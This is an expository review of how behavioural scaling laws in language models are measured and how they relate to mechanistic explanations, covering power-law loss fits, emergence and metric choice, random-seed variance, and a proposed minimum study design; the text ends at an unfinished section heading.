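# Behavioural scaling laws and mechanistic explanation in the study of language model capabilities

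## Scaling trends and mechanisms: the background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers usually train these models in several sizes, and much of the models' behaviour changes regularly with size. A *behavioural scaling law* is a regular relation, often a power law, between a measured output of models and their size, training data or computing budget. The output can be an average prediction error, an exam score, or the rate at which a model invents sources. A *mechanism* is the parts of a model, what each does, and how they interact to produce a behaviour. Researchers can measure a scaling law using only the models' outputs, but to find a mechanism they have to examine the models' internal parts. Connecting a scaling law to a mechanism requires separate methods, which can fail in different ways.

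Scholarly references are a convenient example because a program can check whether a cited paper exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and ran the answers through an automated checker, which agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings. For Llama 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 30% of the references checked out in full. The share was 63% at 70 billion parameters and 72% at 405 billion. Across 16 models from four families, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 79% of the variation in average reference quality.

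The 405-billion-parameter model is better at producing real references, but the curve does not show why. It may have stored more papers during training, or both models may hold much the same papers and the larger one may retrieve them more reliably. Smith and colleagues favour an account in which a model stores more facts than its internal space has dimensions, so the facts interfere with one another, and a larger model has more room and less interference. Their formula fits that account. But they did not look inside any model, they call the study correlational, and they say that their data are consistent with the formula but do not rule out others.

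*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses behavioural tests to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot reach. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it without that passage, two of them with subject and object reversed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% to 23% as model size increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The share stored but not known grew with size, peaking at 33% even when the models could reason before answering. Much of the improvement in this family therefore seems to come from storing more facts. However, "stored" still describes behaviour under an easier prompt, and the test does not show where in Gemma the extra facts are held.

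### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Work on scaling uses four quantities. The first is the number of parameters, $N$, which researchers count in different ways. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left out the embeddings, the tables that turn vocabulary entries and positions into vectors, because the trends were cleaner without them. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so researchers can count either all the parameters or only the active ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the total count predicted such models' scores on obscure factual questions better than the active count did ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). However, Li had excluded questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which builds some of the expected order into the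 test.

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan and colleagues' corpus had about 1.4 tokens per word. The number of training tokens is $D$, and compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate the correction, so $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

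Test loss, $L$, measures a model's prediction error on text held back from training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one eighth gives 2.08. Loss can't fall to zero on real text, because nobody could predict every next word with certainty.

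### The power law

The usual formula for loss as a function of size is

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}}$$

$E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. $A/N^a$ is the excess loss, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. Suppose $a = 0.1$, the floor is 2 nats, and a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 3, so its excess is 1. Doubling the parameters multiplies the excess by $2^{-0.1}$, or about 0.93, which brings the loss to 2.93. Each further doubling removes about 7% of the remaining excess. Ten doublings, to about a trillion parameters, halve the original excess and bring the loss to 2.5.

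On log-log axes, the excess loss above the floor $E$ forms a straight line of slope $-a$. The raw loss does so only if $E$ is zero, so drawing the line requires first estimating $E$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between regimes.

For language models the history starts with Kaplan and colleagues, who trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of $N$ with an exponent of 0.076. Their formula had no floor, so each doubling multiplied the whole loss by 0.95. They knew this couldn't go on for ever, but saw no flattening in their range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and put the floor back, along with a term for data:

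$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the loss added by a model's limited size even when it is perfectly trained, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have raised both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to a training setting. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they are. To test their own estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained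 Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the existing Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Their fitted numbers needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

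$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

Doubling $N$ now multiplies the size term by about 0.79. This factor applies to only a small part of the loss, whereas Kaplan's 0.95 applied to the whole loss, so the two can't be compared directly. For Chinchilla, the size and data terms are each about 0.08 nats, which gives a total loss near 1.97 once the constant term is included. For Gopher, the size term is only 0.05 but the data term is 0.13, for a total of 2.00. The formula therefore predicts that Gopher, the larger model, will do slightly worse than Chinchilla, which matches the observed result.

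The corrected fit also agrees with the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget, and that developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Comparing released models by size alone can therefore confuse the effect of more parameters with the effect of a different amount of training per parameter.

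The three-term formula remains the most popular, though its details are not fully settled. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that it predicts poorly when a model is very large or very small relative to its data, because it treats size and data as independent. Raising the sum of the size and data terms to an additional fitted power cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an artificial data set on which two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, gave estimates that differed 75-fold for the compute needed to reach a given loss far outside the data. It would therefore be rash to treat a fitted exponent as a fact about what goes on inside the network.

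Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular answers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes an experiment that asked models of the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest model gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two. The loss on the correct answer nevertheless fell smoothly as model size increased.

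### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and early layers can affect later ones through it.

A layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel, and an *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron; Kaplan and colleagues call it the feed-forward layer). An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies a mixture of information from them, mostly from those with high weight. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Li cites earlier work which found that MLP layers act as a kind of lookup memory for facts,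 so they are an obvious place to search when a larger model recalls more.

If the residual stream has width $d$, then in the standard design each layer has $4d^2$ parameters in its attention heads and $8d^2$ in its MLP. A network of $n$ layers therefore has $N \approx 12nd^2$ parameters outside the embeddings, two thirds of them in the MLPs. Networks with the same $N$ can differ in depth and width. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 very wide layers with one of 48 narrower layers, each with somewhat over a billion parameters, and found that their losses were within 3% of each other. Any computation that needs more than six sequential steps could exist only in the deeper network, and the difference would hardly show in the scaling curve.

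The *induction head* is the standard example of a component with a known function. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, which are tested on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. In *prefix matching*, the head attends to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared. In *copying*, the head raises the probability that the attended token comes next. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

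This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "cat", the later head finds the position where "cat" was recorded, which holds "sat", and copies "sat". A one-layer transformer has no later layer to carry out the second step, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. Because the test sequences are random, a model can't have memorised which token follows which. How much induction heads contribute to larger models' general ability to learn from their context is less settled.

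### Regularity and mechanism

The reference curve and the induction head correspond to two kinds of explanation that philosophers of science distinguish. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call them covering-law and mechanistic explanations. A covering-law explanation treats a phenomenon as an instance of a law or empirical regularity. For example, this model recalls 63% of references because it has 70 billion parameters, and models of that size do. A mechanistic explanation identifies the component parts, their properties and capacities, how they interact causally, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon.

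The induction head fits the second description. Its parts are two attention heads, one that can record the previous token and one that can match and copy. They interact through the residual stream. Their organisation matters because, if the layers were swapped, the matching step would run before the record existed. The account also implies that disabling the first head should stop the second from finding the match. Millière and Buckner treat interventions of this kind as central to the subject. They draw on a view of causation in which one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed.

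They also warn against mistaking a restatement of the model for a mechanistic explanation. A transformer is a long series of matrix multiplications, and writing them all out would describe the model completely without explaining why it correctly identifies the second president.

Behavioural regularities are valuable even without a mechanistic explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size from a fitted curve, without any theory of what its attention heads would do, and the choice worked. Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of its molecular details, and hoped for an underlying "statistical mechanics" that would explain them. Theorists have since proposed several such explanations, starting from quite different assumptions.

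A trend can raise three questions, which call for different evidence. The first is how much the behaviour changes with size, and answering it requires only good measurement. For the references, the change was from 30% to 72% between the smallest and largest of the three Llama models. The second is under what conditions the behaviour changes, which requires varying the task. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, scores in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 31.5% to 50.8% on questions about what a drug treats, but only from 22.2% to 23.8% on questions about when a drug must not be given, where guessing would score 20%. The benefit of size in this family therefore did not extend to drug facts in general.

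More points on the curve won't show how the change comes about, because Kaplan's 6-layer and 48-layer networks sit at almost the same place on it. Researchers also need to measure what happens inside the models. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) conjectures that predictable changes in behaviour result from predictable changes in internal structure, and begins to investigate this with a transformer of about 142,000 parameters. It has four layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. Its task was to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states, which an ideal predictor would do by tracking how likely each state is. Over 10 million training steps in each of 16 runs, the excess loss fell roughly as a power law, as did the error of a linear readout that recovered those likelihoods from the network's last layer. The experiment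 varied the length of training but kept the network size fixed. In one run that went on ten times longer, the readout error began to rise again while the network was still training. Farrugia-Roberts claims a correlation between the two curves but leaves open whether the better internal representation causes the better predictions.

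## Measuring how a behaviour changes with model size

A curve of behaviour against model size depends on which behaviour the researcher tests, how they score it, which models they compare, how many training runs they make at each size, and what line they draw through the points. Each of these choices can create or hide a jump, or change the slope, even when the models' abilities stay the same.

### The behaviour and the test format

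A test score depends on more than the ability the test is named after. To pass a multiple-choice chemistry exam, a model also has to recognise the format and reply with a letter, and a small model may know some chemistry but fail to do this. Scores can therefore rise with model size because larger models know more chemistry or because they handle the format better, and a plot of score against size doesn't distinguish the two.

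Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of test format on one model, OLMo 7B, using checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. To test analogies, they had the model either write the answer or choose from given answers. To test word prediction, they either read off the probability the model gave to the next word or asked it in the prompt which word came next. In both tasks, the less demanding format (choosing an answer or reading the probability directly) gave higher scores earlier in training. In word prediction, the directly read probabilities soon levelled off at a high value, while those from the explicit question kept climbing. A researcher who used only the question would have reported that the ability was still improving when the direct measure had almost stopped changing.

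If the claim is about whether models write correct answers, the test should make them write answers, even when another format is easier. It helps to state the behaviour in one sentence before choosing a test, because "gives a real reference when asked" and "has stored the paper" call for different tests. The wording of the test also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. A trend that appears under only one wording may be a trend in how models handle that wording.

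### The metric

Much of the argument about scaling curves concerns sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then climb well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

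Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and only an exact match counts. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Exact-match score |
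|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the second row to the fourth, accuracy per token rises by 15 percentage points and the exact-match score by 49. Each row could be a larger model on a smooth scaling curve. In general, for an answer of $K$ tokens and a loss of $L$ per token,

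$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{K} = e^{-KL}$$

so the longer the answer, the later and steeper the rise. The expected number of wrong tokens, $K(1-p)$, falls in step with the error per token and shows no jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. When a model's mistakes cluster in the same answers, it gets more answers entirely right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 could get 80% of answers entirely right and every token of the rest wrong. The formula is only a baseline, so researchers should calculate both scores from the models' actual outputs.

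The first row of the table shows a second problem, which is that a small test can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and the researcher will conclude that it lacks the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With more test questions, all four scored above chance. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping.

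Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of cut-off. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.24 and the others 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. A larger model gives the correct option 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. The score goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, only improves from 0.77 to 0.69. If many questions are this close, a small improvement in the probabilities will raise accuracy sharply.

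Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had labelled emergent there appeared under exact match or the multiple-choice score. That share could be high simply because those two metrics scored most of the tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics rarely showed a jump. They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared.

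The metric argument doesn't account for every case. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of it when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't predict from this at what size the score would jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Neither measure began to improve until the model's pre-training loss, its loss on general text, had fallen below a certain level. Both measures are continuous, so a cut-off in the scoring can't explain the delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also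 concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that jumps only under a pass-or-fail score should still count as emergent. The jump matters to anyone who needs all ten tokens to be right, whatever causes it. But a continuous score is a better guide when looking for a mechanism, because steady improvement on single tokens can be enough to produce a jump in exact matches. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce an apparent threshold that neither group shows alone.

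The BIG-Bench measure of abruptness, which Schaeffer and colleagues also used, doesn't allow a fair comparison between model families with different numbers of sizes. It divides the range of the scores by the square root of the median squared change in score between neighbouring sizes. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% have changes of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the result is 85/10, or 8.5. Four models whose scores rise in equal steps get 3, but ten such models get 9, more than the four with the obvious jump.

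### The models

Released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion performed above chance despite using less training compute. They suggest that PaLM's architecture may have helped, or its training data, which included more code and more text in other languages. Nobody had isolated the cause, because retraining such models with one difference at a time would cost too much.

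The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is another possible cause. PaLM's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. A model that does this has to make four correct predictions to write a four-digit number, while a model with the whole number in its vocabulary has to make only one. Exact-match scoring therefore affects the two models differently, and their losses per token aren't comparable. Researchers can make the losses comparable by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text.

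Many released models have also gone through post-training, further training that teaches them to follow instructions, reason at length or suit people's preferences. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, compared models' internal activity with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. They pooled instruction-following models from several families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and found that activity in larger models more closely resembled activity in one of the brain networks they studied. They also compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version trained further for creativity kept its resemblance to the brain activity behind highly creative answers but not to the activity behind less creative ones, while the version trained for reasoning showed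 the reverse pattern. Post-training therefore changed the measurement at a fixed size, so a correlation with size across a mixed pool of models may partly reflect differences in post-training.

#### Preparation for the test

Developers also prepare their models for particular kinds of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It does not mean leaking the test questions. A developer might add question-and-answer data to the initial training, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark results. They tested 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy $A$ with the formula

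$$A = r + \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c) + \theta T$$

where $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is the training compute, $c$ is the point on the $\log C$ scale at which accuracy starts to rise, and $T$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

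Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same material. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage of newer models fell to half a percentage point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. To check the explanation, they took only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The fine-tuned copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the gaps between new and old models. These gaps disappeared when they then fine-tuned both groups.

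Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also examined ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which newer models had no advantage. The standard versions compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. When the researchers reformatted the questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, the newer models outperformed older ones. Memorising the questions is unlikely to explain this, since only the format had changed, so the newer models were apparently better at the format.

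This also bears on the dispute over emergence. With more fine-tuning, the jumps gradually disappeared and scores began to rise at much smaller model sizes, even on MMLU, where changing the metric had not been enough to remove the jump. Part of the bend that Du and colleagues found may therefore occur because models learn to answer multiple-choice questions at that size.

The adjustment changes what the curve measures. It shows what models of different sizes can do after the same preparation, which suits a study of the effect of size. Researchers studying how released models behave need the unadjusted scores. Fine-tuning also alters the network, so anyone who then looks for a mechanism should examine the same version of the model that produced the curve.

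#### Pooled trends and trends within a family

Suppose an older family has models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters that score 40, 41 and 42%, and a newer family has models of 13, 34 and 70 billion that score 60, 61 and 62%. Across all six models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size is 0.89, and a fitted line rises by 14 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Within each family, the line rises by only two or three points per tenfold increase. Most of the slope across all six models therefore comes from other differences between the families, perhaps in their data or in how they were prepared for the test.

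In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Pythia family, whose training data and tokenizer are public. In each model they extracted 15 circuits for a copying task, using five sets of input words, some common and some rare. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on one task. For each circuit they measured its size, as a share of all the connections in the model, and the share of its connections that also turned up for every other set of words. The correlation between these two measures was 0.96 across all the models, but averaged 0.01 within single models.

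The averages for each model show how this can happen.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Circuit size (% of connections) | Shared by all word sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 30.9 | 73.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 12.3 | 50.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 4.4 | 36.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 9.1 | 38.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 2.8 | 27.2 |

The five models rank in the same order in both right-hand columns, which is enough to produce a very high pooled correlation. But within Pythia-410m, a circuit's size does not indicate how much of it is shared. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pooled correlations reversed or disappeared within individual models, an effect known as Simpson's paradox, for 47 of 80 pairs of measures that compared a circuit's structure with its performance, and for 66 of 80 that compared its structure with the model's internal representations.

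The table also shows that results can be irregular even within a well-controlled family. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, and it departs from the trend in both right-hand columns. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of network shape and skill at the task, and they suspect that skill matters most.

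The same check applies to behavioural curves. For example, Smith and colleagues pooled four model families to get the 79% they reported for references. To see how much of such a figure is due to size, a researcher can fit each family separately, or fit them together with a separate starting level for each. If the slopes within families are much flatter than the pooled slope, the pooled slope is misleading.

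#### Ability scores that may stand for size

Some researchers plot a behaviour against an estimate of ability instead of model size. They condense many benchmark scores into a few hidden variables with names such as "reasoning". Psychologists do this for human test results with latent factor models, which look for scores that rise and fall together from person to person. Kearns argues that the method works less well for language models because larger models do better at almost everything. That alone makes their scores rise and fall together, so the main factor becomes a proxy for the number of parameters.

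Kearns makes the same criticism of observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024. This method uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary most between models, then predicts performance on new tasks from a few of these sums. The first sum again mostly tracks model size. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so its ability estimates fit the quirks of the particular benchmarks.

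Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. A language model's size predicts its abilities, as in a scaling law, and those abilities predict its benchmark scores. Any remaining variation in the scores counts as measurement error. Kearns fitted all three methods to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The structured model beat the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size no longer appeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

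This is good evidence that the older methods mix size with ability, but weaker evidence that the new abilities are real. Models on a leaderboard also differ in their data and preparation, and the size term can absorb any difference that correlates with size. Before concluding that a behaviour depends on reasoning ability, a researcher should check that the reasoning score predicts that behaviour among models of roughly equal size.

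### Repeated runs with different seeds

Two models with the same size, data and architecture can behave differently because training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size because large runs are expensive.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, with 200 models at each size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. The addition models were trained on problems of length 35 or less and tested on length 40. At many sizes they formed two clusters, those that could handle the longer problems and those that mostly failed. On the counting task, plotting performance against size gave a curve with a sudden jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another.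 The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the curves differed because each point was in effect a separate random draw.

This can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a run that learns the skill scores 90%, a run that doesn't scores 5%, and the chance of learning it rises steadily over six model sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
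|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| 6 (largest) | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The typical run's score jumps from 5% to 90% between the third and fourth sizes, although the chance that a run succeeds rises only from 45% to 55%. About 40% of studies with one run at each size would show a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Nearly all the others would show a curve that goes up and down.

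Zhao and colleagues saw much the same in the addition task. The most common score rose abruptly at a certain width or depth, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. The one real threshold was at three layers, where a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. No shallower model did well. But most runs did not succeed until the models were larger still, so a curve based on one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size. In the counting task, the average score even fell over part of the range as the models got wider, because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

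The addition results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cut-off, so the clusters did not come from the pass-or-fail scoring. This is evidence against the strong form of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, that a continuous metric should smooth the jump away. It also counts against the idea that an ability arrives at one fixed size.

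Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored roughly at the guessing level or better. In the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). The training loss had a single smooth peak across runs, so it would not have revealed the split.

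Guessing among four options gives 25%. The lower group had failed to learn the required answer format, and many models in the upper group had learned little else. The experiment therefore mainly shows two clusters in handling the format, and is weaker evidence about knowledge. The runs also shared most of their starting weights, so it is unclear how much models trained separately from scratch would vary. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored at least 25% on the 10% mixture. This agrees with the synthetic tasks, where larger models succeeded more reliably.

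*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the general picture with results from string copying and three other tasks. Larger models acquired the abilities with more of the random seeds and earlier in training, as they learned the attention patterns the tasks depend on. If all training stops at the same step, a small model that would have learned the skill later therefore looks like one that can't learn it. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a workshop paper, reports that in a length-generalisation task, extra depth changed the chance of success while extra width raised the average score of the successful models, so "size" may combine two different effects.

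A handful of runs won't reliably reveal that results fall into two clusters. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time. With 20 runs, the standard error of the success rate is still 11 percentage points, and with 80 it is just under 6. When repeated runs aren't possible, a sudden jump between single models of two sizes is weak evidence of a threshold.

### The fit

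Many model families have only five or six sizes, and some studies use fewer. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) used four, and sensibly fitted a straight line because a more flexible curve might have followed the noise. But four points are too few to show much about where a curve bends. The standard formula with a floor, $E + A/N^{a}$, has three adjustable numbers, so fitting it to four points leaves only one spare point to test the fit.

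Even five accurate points may not distinguish between quite different curves. Let $N$ be the number of parameters in billions, and consider two formulas for a model's error rate:

$$0.60\,N^{-0.10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20 + 0.40\,N^{-0.15}$$

Consider two curves relating error rate to model size, one that falls towards zero as models grow and another that never gets below 20%. Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, they never differ by more than one percentage point. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so it couldn't tell them apart. At a trillion parameters, the first curve predicts an error rate of 30% and the second 34%. Someone who fitted only the second might look for a reason why a fifth of the questions are impossible for any model, when the data are equally consistent with the error rate falling to zero.

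With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to reach the usual 5% level of significance, but two quantities that both rise steadily with size will often pass that mark even if they are otherwise unrelated. Testing models of intermediate size helps to locate a bend in the curve, but widening the range of sizes does more to distinguish between competing curves. The most convincing check is to predict the largest model's score from the others before testing it.

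Many commercial models can't be placed on the horizontal axis because their developers don't publish the number of parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed to calculate training compute, so they included only models with a known number of training tokens. Labels such as "small" and "large" rank models but don't show how much their sizes differ, so they can't be used to calculate a scaling exponent. Guessing a model's size from its price or speed adds an unknown amount of error. If the guess comes from benchmark scores, plotting other benchmark scores against it is circular.

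Researchers can also plot behaviour against a measure other than model size. Du and colleagues plotted ability against pre-training loss, and Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against the models' perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues warn that differences in training data complicate such comparisons between model families. Developers of closed models may not release the probabilities needed to calculate loss or perplexity. An ability score is easier to get, but a curve plotted against one shows how a behaviour changes with general ability, so its slope is not a scaling exponent for size. A study can include closed models as separate points to show whether a behaviour occurs in current systems, but it should leave them out of the fit.

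### A minimum design

The following design is roughly the minimum needed to support a claim that a behaviour changes with model size. Researchers can carry out most of it with public models.

1. Write down the behaviour in one sentence before testing. Test it in at least two formats, one of which demands as little as possible beyond the behaviour itself, and use several wordings of each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends removing any worked examples from the prompt, to see how much of the score depends on them.
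2. Calculate a pass-or-fail score and a continuous score from the same outputs, and report easy and hard questions separately. Use at least 1,000 questions, and more if the smallest models succeed only rarely. Mark the score that guessing would give.
3. Choose one family of base models with the same data, tokenizer and number of training tokens, in at least five sizes that cover a hundredfold range. List the depth and width of each. Repeat the measurement in a second family and fit it separately. If the families may have had different preparation for the test, fine-tune copies of all the models on the same material and report both sets of scores.
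4. Plot every training run as its own point. Where a jump appears, train about 20 seeds at the sizes on either side of it. If that is too expensive, repeat the test on small models, or partly reset and retrain a finished one as Zhao and colleagues did, and describe each large model as a single draw.
5. Fit the simplest curve that suits the data, along with at least one rival that fits about as well. Give the range of slopes the data allow, and predict the largest model's score before measuring it.

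## What the trend supports on its own

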